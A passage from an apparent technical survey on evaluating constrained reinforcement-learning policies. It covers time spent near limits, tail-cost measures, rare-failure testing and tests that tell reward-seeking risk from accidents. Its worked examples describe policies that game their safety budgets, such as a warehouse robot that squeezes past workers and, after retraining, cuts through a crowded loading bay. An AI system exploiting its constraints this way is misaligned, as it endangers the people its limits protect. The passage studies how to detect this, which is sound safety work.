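An optimal policy uses its whole budget whenever the constraint limits its reward, so reaching the budget boundary is not a sign of constraint gaming. Fan and colleagues prove this in their boundary optimality theorem. They therefore treat closeness to the budget as a goal and report "boundary proximity", the absolute difference between the measured mean cost and the budget d. On their navigation task, their method's mean cost stayed closest to the budget, while the two comparison methods settled well below it.

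Boundary proximity depends only on the mean cost, so it does not reflect how cost is spread across episodes. With a budget of 25, it also gives the same score to means of 24 and 26, even though 26 violates the constraint.

An unused budget also doesn't show that a policy is safe. The warehouse robot that squeezes past the workers uses less than half of its budget because no other risk would earn it more reward. Fan and colleagues show that a small increase in cost improves the reward of a policy below its budget when the reward and cost gradients are positively aligned, meaning that changes that raise reward also tend to raise cost.

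Some training methods deliberately keep the policy away from the budget boundary. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a penalty that grows as mean cost approaches d. Inside the limit, its slope is

$$\frac{1}{\tau\,(d - \mathbb{E}[C])} ,$$

where the constant τ controls the shape of the penalty. With d = 25 and τ of at least 1, the penalty is five times as steep at a mean cost of 24 as at 20. They argue that the usual Lagrangian method, by contrast, applies no penalty until the policy violates its constraint. This overstates the difference, because a multiplier that rose earlier in training takes time to fall back. Like the multiplier, the new penalty depends only on mean cost and ignores the tail.

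### How time near a limit becomes risk

Suppose a policy aims to stay a distance m inside a state limit, and an independent Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation σ pushes it off target at each step. The chance of crossing the limit on one step is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The chance of at least one crossing in n steps is

$$1 - \left[1 - \Phi(-m/\sigma)\right]^{n} .$$

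The table gives this chance for 200 steps. The last column replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that has the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom):

| Margin, in standard deviations | Chance of crossing, Gaussian | Chance of crossing, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98% |
| 3 | 24% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 28% |

Widening the margin from three to five standard deviations almost eliminates the risk of crossing the boundary when disturbances are Gaussian, but when they are heavy-tailed, more than a quarter of episodes still include a crossing. Converting time spent near the boundary into a probability of violation therefore requires some knowledge of how large the rare disturbances are.

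The main advantage of measuring boundary time is that it takes little data. If a policy spends 200 steps per episode five standard deviations from the limit, and disturbances are Gaussian, it crosses the limit in about one episode out of 17,000. A test of 100 episodes would almost certainly record no crossings, but it would immediately show how long the policy spends at that distance.

The result also depends on how long disturbances last. If one disturbance persists for all 200 steps, as a steady crosswind might, the chance that an episode crosses a limit three standard deviations away falls from 24% to 0.135%. The expected number of steps beyond the limit is 0.27 in both cases, but with the persistent disturbance, about one episode in 740 spends all 200 steps beyond it. Longer disturbances can therefore make violations rarer but more severe, even if the policy's behaviour doesn't change.

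### Choosing the width

The width ε should reflect the size of the disturbances. In a simulator, an evaluator can restart the system many times from the same state with the same action, measure the standard deviation of the next margin, and then set ε from an acceptable risk of crossing. If designers accept a 1% chance of crossing in 200 steps and the disturbances are Gaussian, the margin must be about 3.9 standard deviations. With σ = 0.05 metres per second, that gives ε ≈ 0.19 metres per second. If disturbances accumulate and the controller needs four steps to react, their combined standard deviation doubles, and so does ε.

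A comparison between policies can look very different at another width. He and colleagues trained three versions of a controller for a simulated leg with 80 muscles. Training often includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. The versions calculated this bonus before squeezing the actions into their permitted range, calculated it afterwards, or left it out. The table shows the share of actions near a limit for several widths, given as percentages of the range. The last row shows the share if actions were spread evenly:

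| Version | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus calculated before squeezing | 56.4% | 64.7% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| No bonus | 10.3% | 19.5% | 29.8% | 43.6% |
| Bonus calculated after squeezing | 2.8% | 9.3% | 18.8% | 33.5% |
| Evenly spread actions | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The ranking is the same at every width, but the ratio between the first and third versions falls from about 20 to 2.3. Reporting several widths shows whether a policy stays right at the limit or only near it.

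A policy can spend time near a limit because of its intended actions or its random exploration. In an earlier version of the leg controller, 89% of actions were within 5% of a limit. He and colleagues recalculated this share for the same states with the randomness removed, and it was still 84%. When they instead kept the randomness and moved the average action to the middle of the range, the share was 78%. Either cause was enough to keep most actions near a limit, so less exploration would not have solved the problem. For a state limit, an evaluator can run the policy with its randomness switched off, although the policy will then visit somewhat different states.

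Disturbances can also vary in size between conditions. Suppose a warehouse robot passes some shelving for 200 of its 1,000 steps and aims to stay 15 cm away from it. Disturbances have a standard deviation of 3 cm on a dry floor and 5 cm on a wet one, and the floor is wet in a tenth of episodes. The same target distance is then five standard deviations on a dry floor but only three on a wet floor:

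| Floor | Boundary time, ε = 16 cm | Boundary time, ε = 4 standard deviations | Chance of hitting the shelving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.006% |
| Wet | 11.6% | 16.8% | 24% |
| All episodes | 12.5% | 4.5% | 2.4% |

With a fixed width of 16 cm, the dry floor looks slightly more dangerous than the wet one. Scaling the width to the disturbances correctly ranks the wet floor as more dangerous, but the overall boundary time of 4.5% is still close to the dry-floor figure because dry floors are so common. Wet floors account for 37% of this boundary time and almost all collisions. Evaluators should therefore report boundary time separately for each rare condition, using a width based on the disturbances in that condition.

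### Time beyond the limit

Boundary time does not count steps on which the policy has crossed the limit. Total cost does, but it ignores their order. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure introduced in 2024, adds information about duration. If L is the length of the longest unbroken run of costly steps in an episode, then

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}[L] .$$

The measure was designed to compare how safely algorithms explore during training. Brief crossings can help a cost critic learn where the limit is, but staying beyond it for long adds little information and may do more harm.

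The following constructed policies all have a mean cost of 20 in episodes of 1,000 steps, with each violating step costing 1:

| Pattern of violations | EMCC | CVaR of cost at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate steps in every episode | 1 | 20 |
| A 2% chance on each step, independently | 1.3 | 28 |
| Four runs of five steps in every episode | 5 | 20 |
| One run of 20 steps in every episode | 20 | 20 |
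| One run of 200 steps in one episode out of ten | 20 | 200 |

EMCC distinguishes the first, third and fourth policies, which have the same total cost in every episode. But it gives the last two policies the same value, because it averages over episodes just as the expected-cost constraint does. Using the CVaR of L instead of its mean would separate them, with values of 20 and 200 at α = 0.1.

A single safe step also splits a run in two. If a robot leaves a hazard zone for one step after every nine inside it, 100 steps contain 90 violations but no run longer than nine. An evaluator can avoid this by merging runs separated by only a few safe steps.

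Whether duration matters depends on the harm. A motor might survive many brief overloads but overheat during a long one, so the length of the longest overload is informative. If each entry into a walkway carries a separate risk of hitting someone, the number of entries may matter more.

Duration is also useful inside the limit. In a second task, a simulated dog has to stand up. The controller that He and colleagues trained for it with the bonus calculated before squeezing had about 46% of its actions near a limit, but each stay there lasted only 1.9 steps on average. The actions jumped directly from one extreme to the other 4.7 times a second. A controller that held one extreme for nearly half the episode would have a similar share of actions near a limit but would behave very differently.

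*CSPO* measures "time to safety", which is how long training takes to bring average episode cost back within the limit after it exceeds the budget. This metric describes recovery during training, so it can't show how long a finished policy stays in a dangerous state.

### When boundary time misleads

Competent behaviour can require a lot of time near a limit. Brahmanage and Kumar trained policies on records of ships in the Singapore Strait, where vessels share narrow lanes, and compared them with the recorded voyages:

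| Policy | Share of time close to another vessel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded voyages | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL (their method) | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

Policies that spent less time near other ships succeeded less often. CCAC, which looks safest by this measure, never completed the task and travelled at an average of 21.4 metres per second, almost five times the speed of the recorded ships. Brahmanage and Kumar caution that coming within 555 metres of another vessel doesn't necessarily mean a collision was imminent.

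The same applies to a speed limit when reward grows with speed. Suppose a robot holds one target speed for 1,000 steps and has a budget of 25 violating steps. With Gaussian disturbances, it can set its target 1.96 standard deviations below the limit and exceed the limit on 2.5% of steps. If the boundary region extends four standard deviations below the limit, the robot's boundary time is about 95%. This uses the budget efficiently and does not concentrate violations in a few episodes.

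Boundary time can also miss a dangerous policy. If a robot accelerates from well below the speed limit to well above it in one step, it spends no steps in the band between. A robot that approaches the limit by v per step spends only about ε/v steps within ε of it, so boundary time gives the least warning of the most abrupt violations. Dividing the margin by v gives the time left before a crossing, which can reveal a fast approach while the margin is still wide. Recording the state more often would also help, if the simulator allows it.

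Errors in the monitor can shift the measured boundary. Suppose the speed limit is 2 metres per second, ε is 0.1, and the sensor reads 5% too low. A true speed of 2.05 appears as about 1.95, so the monitor counts a violation as time near the limit. A true speed of 1.95 appears as about 1.85, so the monitor doesn't count it. The measured boundary time might look ordinary even though the monitor has failed to record both the violations and the near misses as what they were.

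### Reading it with tail concentration

Boundary time is more informative alongside tail concentration. "High" and "low" in the table mean relative to a reference policy with similar mean cost on the same task:

| | High tail concentration | Low tail concentration |
|---|---|---|
| **High boundary time** | The policy may run close to a limit and occasionally suffer a large disturbance. Check whether the costly episodes begin with long periods near the limit, then test larger disturbances. | The policy may be operating efficiently, with small violations spread across episodes. Check the margin in standard deviations and the severity of each violation. |
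| **Low boundary time** | The policy may cross the limit abruptly in a few states. Check the steps before each violation and group the costly episodes by starting conditions. | The policy may be safe, inactive, or over the limit for much of every episode. Check its return, its mean cost, and the true state. |

The robot that speeds throughout one episode in 40 belongs in the lower left cell because its boundary time is near zero and the worst tenth of its episodes accounts for all of its cost. The robot that aims for a speed 1.96 standard deviations below the limit has the same mean cost but belongs in the upper right cell, because the worst tenth of its episodes accounts for only about 13% of its cost.

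The lower right cell is the easiest to misread. A robot that exceeds the speed limit by a wide margin on every step of every episode has a boundary time of zero. Every episode has a cost of 1,000, so the worst tenth of episodes accounts for exactly 10% of the total, the lowest share possible. The problem shows only in the mean cost, which is forty times the budget.

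## Finding the rare states and testing whether risk there earns reward

An evaluator can measure tail concentration and boundary time only in states that the test reaches, and ordinary tests seldom reach rare ones. If a failure has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each episode, a 100-episode test misses it about 90% of the time, and an evaluator needs 2,995 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95% chance of seeing all of ten separate, equally rare failures, the evaluator needs about 5,300.

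The same calculation shows how much a clean test proves. If n independent episodes contain no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

In tasks where an episode can cost at most 1,000, this also limits CVaR:

| Episodes, all with zero cost | Upper bound on the share of costly episodes | Upper bound on CVaR at α = 0.1 |
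|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

With a budget of 25, about 1,200 cost-free episodes would therefore establish tail safety at α = 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The median of five trained agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing for 300,000 episodes, as long as training had taken, would still have had a 7% chance of recording no fall. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

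The test should use the policy that will run in deployment. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to follow recorded movements, points out that failures counted during training come from a noisier policy under randomised conditions. Its method repeatedly tests the deployable version in a separate simulator. It also attributes each failure partly to the preceding ten seconds, because the policy usually drifts off course before it fails.

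### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, apply it to controllers that act over many steps. The basic procedure is:

1. Specify how likely each starting condition and disturbance is in real operation. This gives every possible episode τ a probability density p(τ).
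2. Choose a second distribution q that produces dangerous conditions more often.
3. Run N episodes from q and set F_i to 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise.
4. Weight each episode by how much more or less likely it is in real operation, and average:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)} .$$

Replacing F_i with the episode's cost gives an estimate of mean cost.

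In a constructed example, oil lies on the warehouse floor in one episode out of 1,000, and the robot hits the shelving in 40% of those episodes. The true failure probability is 0.0004. An evaluator puts oil on the floor in half of 1,000 test episodes, so each oil episode has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 200 of them end in a collision, and the estimate is 200 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0004. Its relative standard error is about 6%. Random testing would need about 625,000 episodes to match that.

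This works so well because the evaluator already knew that oil was the danger. A clean-floor episode has a weight of about 2, so a single collision there would add 0.002 to the estimate, five times the supposed total. If the evaluator had tested only oily floors, the estimate would have missed clean-floor collisions. Delecki and colleagues state that the estimate is correct on average only if q can produce every failure that can occur under p.

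Methods that adjust q automatically can also miss failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where such methods can easily overlook the third and produce a biased estimate. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share ε of the samples from the ordinary distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1/ε. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this when they select training data for robots in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*.

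Long episodes are difficult because the weights multiply across steps. If q makes every disturbance in a 1,000-step episode 1% more likely, the episode's weight is about 0.00005. A few episodes with large weights can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues reduce this problem by training a neural network to choose disturbances according to the current state. In a simulation where a controller must keep a pendulum upright, the network learned to push the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning. This produced failures on both sides, while 200 random runs produced none.

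### Splitting a failure into stages

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps towards it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a version for communication networks, which carries over to a robot as follows:

1. Choose a score that rises as the system approaches failure, such as how close the robot is to a worker, and a series of thresholds that ends in failure.
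2. Run episodes from the usual starting conditions. Whenever one crosses the first threshold, save the complete state of the simulator.
3. Start new episodes from the saved states with fresh randomness, and record the share that reaches the next threshold.
4. Repeat until some episodes fail, then multiply the shares.

If F₁, F₂, …, F_K are the events of crossing each threshold, and F_K is the failure itself, then

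$$P(F_K) = P(F_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(F_k \mid F_{k-1}) .$$

A failure that requires passing through five successive stages, each with a 10% probability, has a probability of 0.00001. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that random testing needs about ten million runs to estimate such a probability to within 10%, while splitting needs about 100,000.

The evaluator can set the thresholds in advance or let the results determine them. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) recommends choosing them so that each stage has the same probability, between 0.1 and 0.3. A lower probability makes each stage a rare-event problem itself, and a higher one requires more stages.

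The method needs a score that gives early warning of failure. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for their humanoid because they recorded only whether the agent fell. A distance score would also fail for a robot that jumps from a safe speed to a dangerous one in a single step. Wang, Dong and colleagues learn the score from examples of failures and normal behaviour, but that requires some failures to begin with.

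Restarting in the middle of an episode doesn't help find rare starting conditions. A related method, subset simulation, can alter those conditions in small steps and keep the changes that stay above the current threshold. This suits a quantity such as floor friction better than a hazard that is either present or absent.

### Adversarial search

A search looks for failures directly. Uesato and colleagues guide theirs with a learned failure predictor. Their final humanoid agent failed so rarely that 300,000 episodes would yield only about three examples, too few to train a predictor. They therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker:

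1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of exploration noise and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the other recorded details.
3. Draw many starting conditions from their usual distribution and run the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

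On the humanoid task, the search found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in episodes because training the predictor took 70 minutes. In a driving simulator, the medians were 5 and 1,000 episodes.

The same predictor can guide importance sampling. If f(x) is the predicted failure probability from starting condition x, the evaluator accepts x for testing with probability √f(x) and reweights the results. The square root is optimal when chance also affects the outcome of each run. With this rule, the evaluator tests a condition with a 1% risk ten times as often as an equally common one with a 0.01% risk. On the humanoid task, this method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

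The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final agent. This is plausible for falls but less so for exploitation. A robot may learn only late in training that a side passage saves time, and its earlier failures would then not reveal the risk there.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. They then tried two kinds of search:

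| Method | Episodes | Collisions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | Samples errors at their assumed frequency |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | Trains an adversary that tends to repeat one kind of failure |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | Learns a distribution of errors and finds more varied and more likely failures |

These percentages measure how productive the searches are, not how often the truck would crash. Warner and colleagues also based the errors on the largest ones a safety specification would allow, not on measurements from a real sensor.

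The researchers checked whether the truck could have braked in time to avoid each of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling. Four would have required more deceleration than the truck could produce, so they classed those as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. But a collision that last-moment braking can't prevent may still result from an earlier choice, such as following too closely.

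### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may answer billions of prompts, so even very unlikely responses can matter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful response, instead of labeling one response per prompt as safe or unsafe. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts.

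They convert this probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that among the riskiest prompts, this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In a constructed example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

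Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sizes in their main misuse experiment, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may not hold if users adapt their prompts to get around the model's refusals.

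Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%. A search for the worst prompt would miss this combined risk. Jones and colleagues add that optimised searches can find prompts too unusual to occur in practice, and can miss failures if they vary the wrong part of the input.

The methods therefore give different kinds of evidence:

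| Method | Gives a probability? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Yes, or an upper bound | Enough episodes |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Known frequencies, and samples from every failure region |
| Splitting | Yes | A score that rises before failure |
| Adversarial search | No, unless reweighted as importance sampling | A definition of failure and something to guide the search |
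| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts | Yes, by extrapolation | Test prompts that resemble those in deployment |

### Testing for errors in the representation

Once an evaluator has found some episodes with high constraint cost, the next step is to check whether the policy could have detected the danger. A simulator can reveal signs of aliasing, where the policy cannot distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

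The most direct test holds the observation fixed and varies the hidden state. The evaluator creates pairs of scenes of the passage, with and without a worker kneeling behind the shelf, checks that the camera images are identical, and runs the policy many times from each scene. If the policy has a memory, every run in a pair must start with the same memory. A large difference in cost between the two scenes shows that the observation omits something important, and the system needs another sensor. If the images differ but the policy's internal representation and actions don't, the network has discarded the information, and more training may help.

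*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the state fixed, allows a bounded error in the observation, and calculates bounds on the actions the policy could take as a result. The method with the lowest average cost (1.17) collided in 4.0% of runs, while the paper's own method had an average cost of 1.52 and collided in 1.7%. The collision rates had standard deviations of almost five percentage points, so that difference could be due to chance. The check also covers only one action at a time, so it doesn't show where a sequence of actions leads.

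Another test checks whether variables that the policy doesn't see help predict cost. The evaluator trains one model to predict later cost from the policy's representation and a second to predict it from the representation plus the true state, then compares their errors on new episodes. The faster warehouse robot meets a worker on 10% of visits. The best prediction from its camera image is a cost of 10 every time, which gives a mean squared error of 900. A model that also knows where the worker is can reduce the error to zero.

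He, Tian and colleagues built robot risk models that could serve this purpose. In two sets of simulated tasks, the models took as input simulator variables that the camera-based policies did not receive, 92 in one set and 437 in the other. Their outputs only rank situations by risk, so they would need calibration before anyone used them as probabilities.

Comparing predicted with actual cost in subgroups, such as wet and dry floors, requires no new model but needs enough episodes in each group. If 1,000 random episodes produce no failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.3%. For a condition present in only ten of those episodes, the bound is 26%. Running 300 episodes in each condition without a failure would give each a bound of about 1%. Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. With 100 subgroups and a 5% significance level, about five would look abnormal by chance,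 so the evaluator should repeat the test on new episodes from those groups.

### Testing whether the risk earns reward

To separate exploitation from accident, the evaluator can force a safe action in the suspect states and leave the policy unchanged everywhere else. Running each episode twice with the same starting conditions and random seed, once with the forced action and once without, removes much of the noise. The return that the risk earns is

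$$L = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{policy's own action}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{best safe action}] ,$$

where both averages cover episodes that reach the suspect state. A positive L indicates exploitation, and a negative L indicates an accident.

In a constructed example, a warehouse robot has a budget of 6 for mean cost. It squeezes past workers when the aisle is blocked and slides into shelving when the floor is wet. At a crowded loading bay, it could cut through the crowd for a return of 20 and a cost of 25, but currently goes around it:

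| | Blocked aisle | Wet floor | Loading bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Cost of the policy's own action | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Return from the policy's own action | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| Return from the best safe action | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| L | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Contribution to mean cost | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The robot is exploiting the constraint at the blocked aisle, while its collisions on wet floors are accidents. The designers then multiply the cost at the blocked aisle by ten and retrain. The robot now waits there, but it cuts through the loading bay, which has become the best return for the unused budget. Doing so every time adds 0.20 × 25 = 5 to mean cost. An evaluator who looked only at blocked aisles would miss this and conclude that the problem was solved. Mean cost, measured at the original rates, is still 6. CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 60 to 32.5, but the policy still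 isn't tail-safe.

Correcting the accident can also move risk to other states. If the robot learned to brake on wet floors but its costs were otherwise unchanged, its mean cost would fall by 1 unit. It could then use that room in its budget to cut through the loading bay in a fifth of the episodes where the bay is crowded. The risk would not move if the budget were large enough from the start to cover every risk that earns reward. Retraining can change behaviour by chance, so the evaluator should also retrain several copies with the original costs for comparison.

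The result depends on which safe action the evaluator forces. If the robot had to stop completely on wet floors, and its return fell to 5, risking collisions would appear to increase return. Comparing several safe actions and using the best one avoids this error. The policy may also perform badly after a forced action because it has never been in the resulting situation, which would exaggerate the value of the risk. Retraining the policy with the forced action corrects for this.

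Sometimes the forced action must come well before the violation. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) explains that blocking actions that lead straight into an unsafe state can be too late. For example, a car may already be going too fast to stop. The method calculates all the states a controller might reach. When it finds a possible violation, it works backwards to a point where a different action would keep the system safe, then changes the controller only in the affected regions.

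In a cruise control task, these changes raised the average reward of five controllers from 2,434 to 3,861. This increase under safe actions suggests that the original risks were mistakes, although Kresse and colleagues designed the method for repair and did not test for exploitation. Given the same safety information, their method changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, while a method that retrained the controller changed 97%. Forcing an action is therefore better for measuring how much reward one risk adds, and retraining is better for seeing how the policy adapts.

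For a language model, the closest equivalent is to sample many responses to a prompt that produced a harmful one, keep the safe ones, and compare their predicted rewards with the harmful response's. If the best safe response earns at least as much, the harmful one wasn't necessary for a high reward.

### Limits of simulated tests

A simulator can reveal only the hazards that its designers included. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) compares each target system with a substitute that takes fewer resources to test, and found a robot manipulation task in which only the target system failed. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that learned simulators can also predict overly favorable outcomes for actions that fail. An intervention test in such a simulator could overstate the reward from a risky action and understate its harm.

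A search also depends on how its designer defines failure. Warner and colleagues searched for collisions between the truck and a nearby vehicle, caused by errors in that vehicle's estimated position. Their search could not reveal a failure that began with, say, a missed road sign. Reviewing a random sample of apparently successful episodes can uncover some harms that nobody thought to define.

The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions in the test. If 3,000 episodes without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1%, and the dangerous conditions are ten times as common in deployment, the failure rate there could be 1%.

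Formal verification can cover states that sampling misses. In a simulated driving task, Kresse and colleagues ran a controller 1,000 times without a violation, but their calculation found a possible violation after three steps. Random runs almost never entered some of the regions that the method then changed. The possible violation may be a real but rare failure or a false alarm, because the calculation deliberately overestimates which states the controller can reach.

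## Stricter constraints and how they can be gamed in turn

Designers who find rare, severe episodes can replace the limit on mean cost with a different kind of limit. The table compares five limits, using a budget of d = 25, a tail of α = 0.1 and an episodic cost of at most 1,000. The last column gives the largest share of episodes that could cost 1,000 if all the others cost nothing:

| What the limit applies to | Formula | Largest share of 1,000-cost episodes |
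|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceeding the budget | P(C > d) ≤ α | 1 in 10 |
| Mean cost | 𝔼[C] ≤ d | 1 in 40 |
| CVaR | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | 1 in 400 |
| Mean μ plus a multiple of the standard deviation σ | μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ d | about 1 in 14,500 |
| Every episode | C ≤ d | none |

By this measure, the first limit is weaker than the average constraint. However, it rules out some policies that the average constraint permits, such as one that incurs a cost of 30 in half of its episodes and zero in the rest.

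### Limits on how often a policy exceeds its budget

The limit in the first row is a chance constraint, which is equivalent to requiring VaR at level α to be at most d. Once an episode is over budget, further cost in that episode doesn't affect the constraint.

Limiting how often cost may exceed a threshold changes where an optimal policy takes risks. In the earlier three-state example, a risky action costs 2 in the common state, 10 in the occasional state and 100 in the rarest, which occurs in 1% of episodes. Suppose at most 1% of episodes may cost more than 5. The policy can then always take the risk in the common state. Taking it in either of the other two states counts toward the permitted 1%, however far the cost exceeds 5, so the policy ranks those states by gain alone. If the risky action gains 6 in the occasional state and 10 in the rarest, the best policy takes it every time the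 rarest state occurs. Under the average constraint, the policy took the risk in the rarest state only if the gain there was above 50.

*Comparison of Various Risk Measures for an Optimal Portfolio* (Meral, 2019) explains a similar effect that Basak and Shapiro found in finance in 2001. Their investor maximises expected utility but must keep the probability of ending below a wealth floor at or under a set level. Each market outcome has a state price, which is the cost today, per unit of probability, of receiving one unit of money in that outcome. State prices are high in bad markets, so protection against those outcomes is expensive.

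The following constructed example has an investor with logarithmic utility and a starting wealth of 100. The VaR limit allows at most a 10% chance of ending below 90. The expected-loss limit, an alternative that Meral also analyses, allows an average shortfall below 90 of at most 3:

| Market | Probability | State price | Final wealth, no limit | Final wealth, VaR limit | Final wealth, expected-loss limit |
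|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.6 | 167 | 153 | 143 |
| Middling | 40% | 1.25 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Worst | 10% | 2 | 50 | 46 | 60 |

Under the VaR limit, the investor buys just enough protection to reach the floor in middling markets and leaves the worst markets uninsured, because they cost the most to insure. Paying for this protection reduces wealth in the worst markets from 50 to 46. Basak and Shapiro proved, for a standard family of utility functions, that expected extreme losses are at least as large with a VaR limit as without one. The expected-loss limit avoids this because it depends on the size of the loss, so the investor buys partial protection for the worst markets.

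For a trained policy, the equivalent of a high state price is a state where behaving safely means giving up a lot of reward. A chance constraint lets the policy behave unsafely there, provided such states are rare enough.

Li, Lyu and Wei (2026), in *Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint*, extend the analysis to managers who receive a salary and stock options. These managers share in gains but lose little more when a failing firm gets worse. In the main numerical example, a firm that starts the year at a value of 1 ends it either above 1.82 or bankrupt if there is no VaR limit. Under a strict VaR limit, the manager keeps the firm exactly at the required floor in some intermediate states, but the firm still goes bankrupt in the worst states.

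A binding limit with a floor below 1.82 always makes bankruptcy less likely. With a higher floor, it does so only if α is smaller than the bankruptcy probability that the manager would choose without the limit. Otherwise, the manager meets the floor in middling states by letting at least as many bad states end in bankruptcy as without the limit. Bankruptcy therefore becomes more likely only under an extreme limit, since a floor of 1.82 requires the firm to grow by 82% in a year. A sufficiently strict limit can also lead the manager to choose riskier projects when the firm is already doing badly, which Li and colleagues call gambling for recovery.

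### Replacing a count of violations with the mean and variance

Chance constraints are also hard to train on. The direct method scores each episode 1 if it exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise, and limits the mean score. Estimates of this mean are noisy because violations are rare, which also hampers a cost critic. If 2% of episodes exceed the budget, the standard error from a batch of 100 episodes is 70% of the true value.

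Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the indicator with a condition on the mean and standard deviation of episodic cost. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with a mean μ below d,

$$P(C \ge d) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2} .$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives the condition in the fourth row of the first table. At α = 0.02, the multiple √(1/α − 1) is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

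The condition is strict because it has to cover the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so it also guarantees that CVaR is within the limit. At α = 0.1, the 90/10 policy is such a worst case, because its μ + 3σ is 10 + 90 = 100, the same as its CVaR. The policy with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 passed the CVaR test at α = 0.1, but it fails this one because its μ + 3σ is about 96.

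With this condition, every episode that has any cost helps to estimate the constraint, whereas the indicator method uses only violations and a CVaR method uses only the tail. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to the number of episodes it uses. Their method, Canary, is therefore well suited to costs that occur in every episode, such as battery use. If a policy is harmless in 99.9% of episodes, only about one episode in 1,000 provides information about cost, and the advantage disappears. They acknowledge that Canary needs frequent costs, so it helps least with the rarest disasters.

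They tested it on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot runs on a limited battery in EcoAnt, a robot heads for a goal past hazards in PointGoal, and an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles in IcyLake. At most 2% of episodes could exceed the cost limit. The table shows averages over the second half of 30 training runs for four of the five methods they compared:

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Return |
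|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | No constraint (PPO) | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
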